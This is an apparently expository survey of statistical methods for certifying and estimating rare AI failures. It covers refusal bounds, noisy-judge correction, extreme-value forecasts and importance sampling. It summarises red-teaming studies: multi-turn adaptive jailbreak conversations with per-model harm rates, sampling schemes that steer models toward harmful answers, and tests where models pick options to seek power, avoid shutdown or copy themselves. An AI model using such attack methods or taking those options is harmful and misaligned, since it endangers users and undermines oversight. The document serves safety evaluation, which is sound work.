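Some methods use the CVaR without bounding it. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, calibrate a filter so that the worst answers it drops are, on average, more inaccurate than the worst answers it keeps. Their guarantee covers only this difference, so the kept answers could still be very bad.

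### How much a system has to refuse

A system can meet any target by refusing every request, so a certificate is useful only if the system still answers most of them. Kotte derives the minimum share it has to refuse. Let μ be the mean loss when the system answers everything, α the target for the mean loss of the answers it gives, and M the largest possible loss. If the system answers a share p of inputs, those answers contribute at most αp to μ, and the inputs it refuses contribute at most M(1−p). Therefore μ ≤ αp + M(1−p), which rearranges to

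share refused ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

In one of Kotte's tests, models must find the names of people, places and organizations in news text. A model with 72 billion parameters has a mean loss of 0.24 on this task, so to reach a target of 0.10 it must refuse at least 15.6% of inputs. A model with 3 billion parameters has a mean loss of 0.42 and must refuse at least 35.6%. On a set of factual questions where the models' mean loss was 0.80, the minimum refusal rate is 78%. Neither more calibration data nor a tighter bound can lower these minimums.

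The minimum depends on how refusals are counted. Kotte averages over the answers given, while Chen and colleagues count a refusal as an answer with zero loss. Under the second convention, the minimum for a mean loss is (μ−α)/M, or 14% for the larger model.

Reaching the minimum requires a confidence score that picks out exactly the worst answers. The best score in Kotte's tests, which measures how well repeated answers agree, ranked a wrong answer below a right one about 82% of the time on trivia questions and less reliably on most other tasks. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets up to 0.20. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them, and the most successful method certified 80. That method treats each observation as a bet against the claim that the risk is too high. All the certified combinations met their targets on the test data. Even with a target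 of 0.40, the share certified was only 28% for finding names, 13% for answering questions and 19% for classification.

For rare harms, this minimum is hardly a constraint. Cutting a harm from 1 in 100,000 answers to 1 in a million requires refusing only about nine inputs in a million, if the filter can find them. Finding them is difficult, and so is collecting enough data to show that the filter worked.

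### Certifying whole conversations

The losses so far are each computed from a single answer, but an attacker can spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model reveals dangerous information at any point in a conversation, which requires defining a probability distribution over conversations.

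The researchers start with 68 harmful goals from a public benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, language models write related but less harmful questions, and the researchers keep 100 of them. They link two questions if their similarity in meaning, by a standard measure, is between 0.4 and 0.8, so that linked questions are related but not near-copies. A conversation consists of five different questions, chosen by one of four rules.

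The simplest rule draws questions at random from the 100 and gives each a 20% chance of carrying a jailbreak, which is text designed to overcome refusals. Two other rules follow the links from question to question, and one of them always ends close to the harmful goal. The adaptive rule favors linked questions closer to the goal after the model answers, and ones further away after it refuses.

For each goal and rule, the researchers sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer. The table gives the median lower and upper limits over the goals in each category.

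| Model | Cybercrime, random with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, adaptive | Chemical and biological, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.0–7.1% | 0.5–13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 0.1–10.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% | 10.1–33.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% | 14.6–40.3% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% | 45.2–73.5% |
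| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 21.2–48.8% |

These intervals are strong evidence that some models are unsafe under attack. For DeepSeek-R1, the typical lower limit for cybercrime with jailbreaks is above 70%. The intervals are much weaker evidence of safety, because 50 conversations without a harmful answer still leave an upper limit of 7.1%. The results also depend heavily on the choice of rule. On cybercrime, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the jailbreaks fairly well but did much worse against the adaptive rule.

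Wang and colleagues also compared their lower limits with the results of simpler tests. In 157 of the 160 cybercrime tests of DeepSeek-R1, the lower limit was more than five percentage points above the share of single questions that drew a harmful answer. Part of this difference arises because five questions give a model five chances to fail. The lower limit exceeded the result for fixed five-question conversations by that margin in only 22 tests. Chaudhary and colleagues have since written a three-question version of this kind of specification as a short program in Lumos.

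*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) also offers certificates for conversations. Its formal guarantee covers only attacks that make small changes to the text, such as altering a few characters, and not attacks that work through meaning, such as leading up to a harmful request step by step. The certificate also depends on an automatic detector to decide what counts as harmful.

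### When most alarms are false

Wang and colleagues did not correct for GPT-4o's mistakes, so their intervals bound the probability that GPT-4o flags a conversation. Those mistakes may matter little for DeepSeek-R1. But for Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological goals, the interval of 0.1–10.6% corresponds to a single flagged conversation in 50, which GPT-4o could have flagged by mistake.

The problem is much worse for rare harms. Suppose 1 in 100,000 answers is harmful, and the judge misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. Among 10 million answers, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 80 of them along with about 10,000 harmless answers. More than 99% of the flags are therefore false, and the share of flagged answers is about a hundred times the true rate of harm.

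Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Flagged answers consist of true and false alarms, so

flagged rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

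true rate = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the flagged rate is 0.00100799. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 0.001 and dividing by 0.799 gives 0.00001, the correct answer. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the tester overestimates the false-positive rate by just 1%, as 0.00101, the corrected rate is negative. If she underestimates it by 1%, the corrected rate is 0.000023, more than double the true rate. An error in the true-positive rate matters much less. Using 0.7 instead of 0.8 raises the result by only 14%.

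To estimate the false-positive rate with a relative standard error of 1%, the tester needs about 10,000 false alarms, so people must check about 10 million harmless answers. People who read that many answers from the model would find about 100 harmful ones and could estimate the true rate from those without any correction.

### Certifying with a noisy judge

The correction works better when failures are common. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build it into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a target α. They convert the target into a flagged rate, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. People label a small sample of answers to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, and the judge alone labels a much larger sample. The model passes if its flagged rate is below the converted target by a margin that allows for chance in both samples.

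Suppose the target is a 25% failure rate, the judge labels 10,000 answers, and people label 100, of which 25 are failures. If the judge appears to catch 90% of failures and to flag 10% of good answers, the converted target is a 30% flag rate. The margin at 95% confidence is five percentage points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 25% of answers, which corresponds to a failure rate of 18.8%. With the 100 human labels alone, the model would pass at an observed failure rate of 17.9%, so the 10,000 machine labels raise the passing failure rate by less than one percentage point. If the tester knew the judge's two rates exactly, the model could pass at a failure rate of about 24%, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

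In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful chatbot answers, Feng and colleagues found that their test passed more of the models that deserved to pass than a test using only human labels when the judge was good, but could do worse when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct the average of the machine labels without estimating the judge's two rates, usually did better than their test. None of the practical methods did as well as a tester who knew the judge's rates.

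Feng and colleagues say their method controls false passes in finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks to zero only as the samples grow, including the sample of human-labeled failures. They acknowledge that the approximation may lose precision when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 100 answers will almost certainly contain no failures, so the tester cannot use it to estimate how many failures the judge misses.

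They also derive a condition for when the judge is worth using at all, given large samples. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge misses 20% of harms, its false-positive rate must be below about 1 in 200,000, even if the target is barely above the true rate. The judge in the earlier example has a false-positive rate about 200 times that limit.

For rare harms, it makes more sense to have people read the flagged answers. In the example, they would read about 10,080 answers instead of 10 million and find the 80 harmful ones. False alarms would take time to read but would not distort the result. The tester would still have to allow for the 20 harmful answers the judge missed. Suppose the judge caught 40 of 50 answers already known to be harmful, and people then find no harmful answers among those it flags from a million. At 95% overall confidence, the upper bound on the rate of harm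 is 5.6 in a million, compared with 3.0 for a perfect judge. This bound assumes that the 50 known examples are representative of the harmful answers the model would give in use. If nobody has seen the model produce the harm, someone has to invent the examples, and the judge may be better at recognizing those than real ones.

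## The case for extrapolating with extreme-value theory

Even with a perfect judge, a thousand clean trials certify only that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. That is little help to a developer deciding whether to release a model that she expects to receive a billion queries. People who favor extrapolation point out that a test contains more information than a count of failures. Some queries come closer to failure than others, and how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more serious may indicate how often they turn into failures. Jones and colleagues compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold the deep water is. The prediction fails if the pattern changes further down, as in lakes where the temperature drops abruptly at some depth. Extreme-value theory gives mathematical reasons to expect a regular pattern in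 many tails.

### Two limit theorems

The central limit theorem explains why averages of very different kinds of data follow roughly the same bell curve. There is a similar result for maxima. Take the largest of n independent losses, then shift and rescale it so that its distribution does not simply drift upward as n grows. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if this distribution approaches any limit other than a single point, the limit must be, apart from a shift and a change of scale,

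H(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

When ξ = 0, this becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution. The tail index ξ is the only feature of the original losses that affects the limit's shape.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem covers every loss above a high threshold u. Under the same condition, the amount by which these losses exceed u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(L − u > y, given L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

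The approximation improves as u rises. The index ξ is the same as for the maximum, but the scale σ depends on the threshold u. When ξ = 0, the right-hand side is e^(−y/σ).

If ξ is negative, losses have a finite upper limit, which the fitted distribution puts at u + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, large losses become rarer at a roughly exponential or similar rate, as in normal and log-normal distributions. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and follows a power law. With ξ = 0.5, for example, a loss twice as large as an already large one is only about four times as rare.

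The theorems do not guarantee that a limit exists, though Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) note in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* that essentially all common distributions used in applications have one. A loss that is always 0 or 1 has no such limit, because its maximum is 1 as soon as there is a failure. Extrapolating the failures of an AI system therefore requires a graded score that measures how close each input came to causing a failure.

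### Estimating quantiles and tail averages

In the peaks-over-threshold method, an analyst chooses u, records how far each larger loss exceeds it, and finds the ξ and σ that make those excesses most likely. The share of the sample above u gives an estimate of P(L > u). Multiplying this share by the generalized Pareto probability gives the chance of any larger loss, including one larger than every loss in the sample. To get the quantile, the analyst sets the product equal to 1−β and solves for the loss. Averaging the quantiles from β up to 1 gives the CVaR. With s = P(L > u)/(1−β), the results are

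quantile = u + (σ/ξ) × (s^ξ − 1)

CVaR = u + (quantile − u + σ) / (1 − ξ)

When ξ = 0, the quantile is u + σ ln s and the CVaR is larger by σ, consistent with the formulas for an exponential distribution in *New Bayesian method for estimation of Value at Risk and Conditional Value at Risk* (2023).

Suppose 200 of 10,000 losses exceed a threshold of 10, the fitted σ is 5, and the analyst wants to estimate the loss exceeded in only 0.01% of cases. The sample contains only about one loss that large, and a distribution-free bound on this quantile would need 29,956 losses. The fitted tail still gives an estimate, but it depends heavily on ξ.

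| ξ | Quantile at 99.99% | CVaR at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 23.3 | 24.1 |
| 0 | 36.5 | 41.5 |
| 0.3 | 75.0 | 110.0 |
| 0.6 | 201.9 | 502.1 |

With 200 excesses and a true ξ of 0.3, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.09. Lowering ξ by about that much, from 0.3 to 0.2, reduces the CVaR from 110 to 75 if σ stays the same.

When ξ is 1 or more, the CVaR is infinite. At ξ = 1, losses ten times as large are one-tenth as common. Each tenfold band of losses, such as 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000, therefore adds the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many bands. For larger ξ, each band adds more than the one before. The CVaR formula still gives a number when ξ is above 1, but that number is meaningless and can lie below the threshold.

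A high threshold leaves few losses to fit, while a low one includes losses that do not yet follow the limiting shape, which biases the estimate. For heavy tails, Troop and colleagues estimate this bias and subtract it, so they can use a lower threshold and fit more data. They also derive a confidence interval for the CVaR that is valid in the limit of large samples. The standard estimate had this guarantee only if one assumed that the generalized Pareto shape was exact.

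### Forecasting rare language-model behavior

Jones and colleagues apply the theory to language models through the elicitation probability, which is the probability p that one fixed query makes the model produce a given behavior. A query that draws a refusal in one test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, and this is the graded score that extrapolation requires. They convert p into the score

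ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a line through it can continue indefinitely without giving a probability above 1.

They assume that the highest scores behave like those of a distribution with a Gumbel limit, the case ξ = 0. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then in the tail

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and then convert ψ back into a probability.

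They chose the Gumbel case by analogy with the scaling laws of language-model training, where the logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Trying more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization, so they expect a similar line. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it. The assumption also implies that, with enough queries, at least one will elicit the behavior almost every time it is tried, so it would fail for a model whose elicitation probabilities never exceed 1%.

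The fitted line yields forecasts of three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one instance of the behavior when the model answers each of n queries once.

For aggregate risk they simulate a deployment, drawing ordinary queries from the test results and rarer ones from the fitted tail.

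### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a test shows that the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.001. At these two thresholds, −log p is 9.21 and 6.91, so moving to queries that are ten times rarer multiplies −log p by 0.75. The straight-line extrapolation assumes that each further tenfold step multiplies it by 0.75 again.

| Share of queries | −log p | Elicitation probability at which the share starts |
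|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 9.21 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| Top 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| Top 0.01% | 5.18 | 0.0056 |
| Top 0.001% | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| Top one in a billion | 1.23 | 0.29 |

The forecast worst-query risk over 100,000 queries is therefore about 2%. Under the same line, the aggregate risk is much higher, with a 42% chance that the top 1% of those queries alone produce the behavior at least once. About one query in 6.6 million is forecast to elicit the behavior more than 10% of the time.

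Small measurement errors have a large effect on the forecast. If the top 0.1% really started at 0.002, the forecast for the top 0.001% would be 5.9%, and if it started at 0.0005, the forecast would be 0.57%. Changing one measurement by a factor of two in either direction therefore produces a tenfold range of forecasts, even when extrapolating by only two orders of magnitude.

### How accurate the forecasts were

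To test misuse, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each, meant to extract harmful information. The researchers used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

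Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, because computing it takes only one pass through the model. The same information can be worded in many other ways, so this probability can be far below the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues later found a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with less compute.

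The experiments on misaligned actions used about 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability here was the chance that it chose the misaligned option.

The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, and so assumes that −log p is log-normal. It uses every query, so the many ordinary ones largely determine its forecast of the tail. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

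| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line was better on every row, which supports fitting the tail separately from the rest. But the two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged the misaligned-action probabilities over sets of ten questions.

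An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude corresponds to a factor of 50. For misuse, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average to produce that error. Going from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries reduced the line's average error by 0.68, but reduced the log-normal fit's by only 0.08.

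In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the key word. The method's forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Using the highest probability seen in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

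For safety, an underestimate is usually the more dangerous error. The line underestimated the worst-query risk for misuse in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces this bias to how the method plots scores, which treats the highest of 1,000 as a one-in-1,001 event. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the highest score's rarity is closer to one in 1,800, so the fitted scores rise too quickly with rarity.

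### What the forecasts leave out

Jones and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals and list them as future work. Some uncertainty would remain even if the fitted line were exactly right, because the worst of 100,000 queries varies from one deployment to another. In the worked example, the worst query's elicitation probability would fall between 1.2% and 6.9% in 90% of deployments. Fitting the line to ten points adds further uncertainty.

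The limit theorems do not supply the missing interval, because they describe what happens as the threshold or the sample size grows without limit. They do not establish whether the top ten of a thousand queries are far enough into the tail for the limit to be a good approximation. Those ten points span only the range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. The experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand queries to a billion takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such deployments with only slightly more extrapolation on the graph, but they have no data at that scale.

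Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish two assumptions behind the forecast: the line stays straight out to the scale of deployment, and the test includes the kinds of query that cause the highest scores. If an unusual kind of attack is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only ordinary queries, and the forecast can be much too low, as it was for all eleven models they tested on toxic user prompts. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* warns that other tail fits can also mislead.

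If scores on common queries carry little information about rare ones, a better formula cannot fix the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large training set into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error. The training only lowers risk scores, so that the model does not become predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to reduce risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. But the method cannot correct forecast errors caused by a kind of attack that is absent from the training set.

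### Hedging against a wrong tail

Another response is to allow for error in the fitted tail by reporting the worst CVaR among all distributions close to it. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) shows that standard definitions of "close" can make this value too large to be useful.

One standard choice, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose losses have an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the CVaR for the worst 0.1% is 7.9. If losses may move by 0.1 on average, the worst case adds 100 to each of the largest 0.1% and leaves the rest unchanged, which raises the CVaR to 107.9. The CVaR for the worst 0.01% can rise by 1,000.

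Other measures of closeness limit how much the outcomes can be reweighted. With the chi-squared divergence, as the tail share shrinks, the ratio of the worst-case CVaR to the original levels off at about two for an exponential tail and grows without limit for a heavy tail. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, even a small neighborhood of a heavy-tailed distribution contains distributions with an infinite mean, so the worst-case CVaR is infinite. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) describes an earlier result for a related divergence, in which the worst-case tail keeps an extreme-value form but has a different tail index.

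Deo keeps the observed distribution up to a quantile the data can estimate well and attaches a fitted tail beyond it. He then uses a divergence whose penalty grows exponentially as the weight on an outcome increases, which excludes tails heavier than the fitted one. As the sample grows and the tail share shrinks, the worst-case CVaR grows at the same rate as the true CVaR. Their ratio approaches 1 for light tails, but for heavy tails only the ratio of their logarithms does, so the estimate can remain wrong by a constant factor.

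These guarantees require the true tail to belong to one of two broad families, one heavy and one light, neither of which includes the log-normal distribution. They are also asymptotic, and the user chooses the size of the neighborhood instead of deriving it from a confidence level. Excluding heavier tails keeps the answer finite but removes protection against a fitted tail that is too light, which is the error that matters most for safety.

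In simulations with 500 samples, the method's estimate was at least as large as the true CVaR in more than 95% of runs. When Deo replaced 10% of the data from a heavy-tailed distribution with log-normal values, this share fell to between 87% and 93%. He also tested the method on 30 windows of 200 claims each from Danish fire-insurance records. In 26 of the windows, the estimated CVaR for the worst 3% was at least as large as the value from the full dataset. The worst 3% of 200 claims is six claims, so this test required little extrapolation beyond the data.

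## The case for steering samples towards rare failures

Suppose a model fails once in a million uses. A tester who samples uses at random needs about 100 failures to bring the standard error of her estimate down to 10% of the true rate, and collecting them takes about 100 million uses. Supporters of rare-event simulation propose making failures common during the test and then correcting the estimate to account for the change. The correction follows from the rules of probability and requires no assumption about the tail's shape. The tester also usually sees real failures, instead of extending a curve beyond the last one.

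Engineers, physicists and financial analysts steered samples towards rare events long before machine learning researchers did. Uesato and colleagues (2018) estimated failure rates of agents in simulated driving and humanoid control, using the failures of related but less robust agents to learn which situations were dangerous. Webb and colleagues (2019) instead used multilevel splitting to estimate how often image classifiers fail when failures are rare.

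### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws samples from a substitute distribution, the proposal, in which failures are more common than in the true one. She gives each failure a weight, which is its true probability divided by its probability under the proposal. If p is the true distribution, q is the proposal, and h(x) is 1 when x is a failure and 0 otherwise, then

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

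where the n samples xᵢ come from the proposal.

Suppose a model answers a request harmfully with probability one in 10,000, and the proposal makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, so that 10% of its answers are harmful. About 50 of 500 samples will be harmful. Each of these has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of 13% of the true rate. Random sampling would need about 555,000 answers for the same precision.

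The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate. The proposal produces x with probability q(x), and multiplying this by the weight p(x)/q(x) gives back p(x). The argument works for any proposal that gives every possible failure a positive probability, even a badly chosen one. What a bad proposal increases is the variance of the estimate,

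(1/n) × [Σ p(x)²/q(x) − μ²]

where the sum runs over all failures and μ is the true failure rate. A failure that is much less likely under the proposal than in reality adds a very large term to this sum. The best proposal produces only failures, in proportion to their true probabilities. Every weight then equals μ, and a single sample gives the exact answer. But building that proposal would require knowing μ already, so testers have to look for an approximation.

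Good approximations are hard to find for language models. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between the model and the proposal compound, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. If the proposal gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability 1% lower than the model does, that answer's weight is about 150.

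### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal by trial and error. The tester draws samples from a first proposal, notes which ones failed, shifts the proposal towards the features those failures share, and repeats. She weights each failure by p(x)/q(x) when updating, so that the proposal approaches the ideal one instead of favoring whatever it already produced most often. If failures are too rare to appear in the first round, she can use a graded score, treat the worst-scoring samples as provisional failures, and require worse scores in later rounds.

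In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to school mathematics problems. They used nine templates, each with about 100,000 possible variations of names and numbers. A model answered each problem several times and failed if the majority vote was wrong. The failures were highly concentrated. On a template about juggling, 82% of the open model gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

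The proposal assigned a probability to each possible value of each name or number. After every round, the researchers moved each probability a tenth of the way towards that value's weighted share among the failures. After ten rounds, they mixed the result with the original distribution, a precaution called defensive sampling. If 10% of the samples come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

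Steering helped most for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where random sampling needed 156 times as many problems to produce an equally narrow confidence interval. This was exceptional, as the median factor was 4.6 among the 17 combinations of model and template with the largest number of votes and 10% defensive sampling, and one combination showed no benefit. Voting matters because it removes haphazard errors and leaves those that recur on particular problems. With four votes instead of 16, the factor of 156 dropped to 1.06.

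The estimates were precise enough to separate models that all answered more than 99.9% of a template's problems correctly. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. But Kim and colleagues reported only settings whose 99% intervals contained a reference rate in 98 to 100 of 100 repetitions. They had calculated that rate from a billion resampled results. Someone testing a new system has no reference rate, so they cannot tell which settings give reliable intervals. The method also needs some failures to start from, because a round with no failures leaves the proposal unchanged.

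### Random inputs

Most inputs to a language model do not come from a template with a few blanks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code and English words, and studied how often a small model's most probable next token would be a particular target token. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and chose 256 targets for each pairing of model and distribution, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They obtained the reference rates from 4.3 billion random inputs but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, so random sampling would almost always have estimated zero.

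Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods use gradients to estimate how replacing a token would change the model's score for the target. One method adjusts the probabilities at each position separately. The other moves from string to string, changing one token at a time, and can therefore find tokens that matter only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Both did better than the other methods Wu and Hilton tested, which fit a distribution to the model's internal activations to try to estimate the probability of a rare output without having to find one.

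This setting is artificial, as they acknowledge. A developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. The behaviors that matter for safety usually take many tokens, and real prompts are not strings of independent tokens.

### Random answers to a fixed request

Angell and colleagues studied whole answers and held the request fixed. In all five of their models, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request instead of taking only the most probable one. It rose from 0.3% to 17.9% in Olmo 3 7B, the model least prone to harmful answers, and from 16.6% to 99.5% in Llama 3.2 1B, the most prone.

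For the proposal, the researchers used an altered version of the model that refuses less often. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they mixed its token probabilities with the original model's and let the original take over after the first part of the answer. Tokens written by the original add nothing to the variation because their probability is the same in both distributions. The researchers chose the settings by using the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests, then applied them to every request.

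With 1,000 samples per request, most of the estimates were close to those from 10,000 random samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. That saving is much smaller than in the idealized example, where every harmful answer had the same weight. The comparison also covers only fairly common harms, because 10,000 random samples are too few to measure rates far below one in 10,000 well, and it left out requests whose random samples contained no harmful answer. The judge's errors also affect the estimates.

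Angell and colleagues then had another model write 25 neutral rewordings of each of 309 requests. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. For another, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%, though 5 in a trillion is too small to verify by random sampling. When the researchers sampled at random from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear sooner. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the risk when many users make the same request in their own words.

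Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rarer events by training a copy of the model to serve as the proposal, with a penalty for departing from the original to keep the importance weights stable. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion, in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with a probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the computation used for training. Individual estimates could still be far off. For GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate and events rarer than one in 10 million, the 95th-percentile error of repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

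Other methods guide the sampling in different ways:

- Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly rewrite part of a text, favor changes that make a chosen score more extreme, and then reweight the results. They report a 100-million-fold improvement over direct sampling, but when Yang and colleagues ran the method on their own events, it found no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000.
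- Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, learns a function that steers partly written answers towards the rare event. According to Yang and colleagues, learning it requires examples of the event, and getting them can itself be a rare-event problem.
- Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the company Goodfire, blend a model with a less safe variant, measure how often blends comply with a harmful request, and extend a straight line through the logarithms of those rates to the original model. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than random sampling to tell requests that Qwen 3 4B sometimes complied with from those it never did in 100,000 tries, but it depends on the line staying straight, much as tail extrapolation does.

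### Multilevel splitting

Splitting replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. If the thresholds u₁ to u₆ rise in severity and u₆ marks a failure, then

P(L ≥ u₆) = P(L ≥ u₁) × P(L ≥ u₂, given L ≥ u₁) × … × P(L ≥ u₆, given L ≥ u₅)

The tester draws 1,000 random samples and sets u₁ at the lowest loss among the worst 100. She discards the other 900, then copies and slightly alters the worst 100 until she has 1,000 samples whose losses are all at least u₁. She sets u₂ from the worst 100 of these in the same way, and repeats. Each step keeps the worst tenth of the samples, so six steps reach an event with probability one in a million.

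If the samples at each level were independent, each factor of 0.1 would have a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. For small errors, the squared relative errors of a product approximately add up, giving 0.054 for six levels, which is a relative error of about 23%. Random sampling would take about 18.5 million samples to reach the same precision, compared with 6,000 here. The real error is larger, because altered copies of the same survivor tend to be similar.

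*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses this procedure to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long answer. Its method, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt using a small open model's vocabulary. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt, which RareTrap keeps only if the model's answer to it is still long enough for the current level.

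For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the first three thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Of the 1,000 samples beyond the third threshold, 33.5% reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The estimate used 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would produce only about one such answer on average. For GPT-5.4 at "xhigh" effort, the estimate was 1.3% and used 1,900 queries.

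In four configurations where Eshra and colleagues also sampled at random, the average estimate from five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from random sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered. The estimates also depend on how one defines a random prompt, and replacing the small open model changed some of them by up to a factor of 100.

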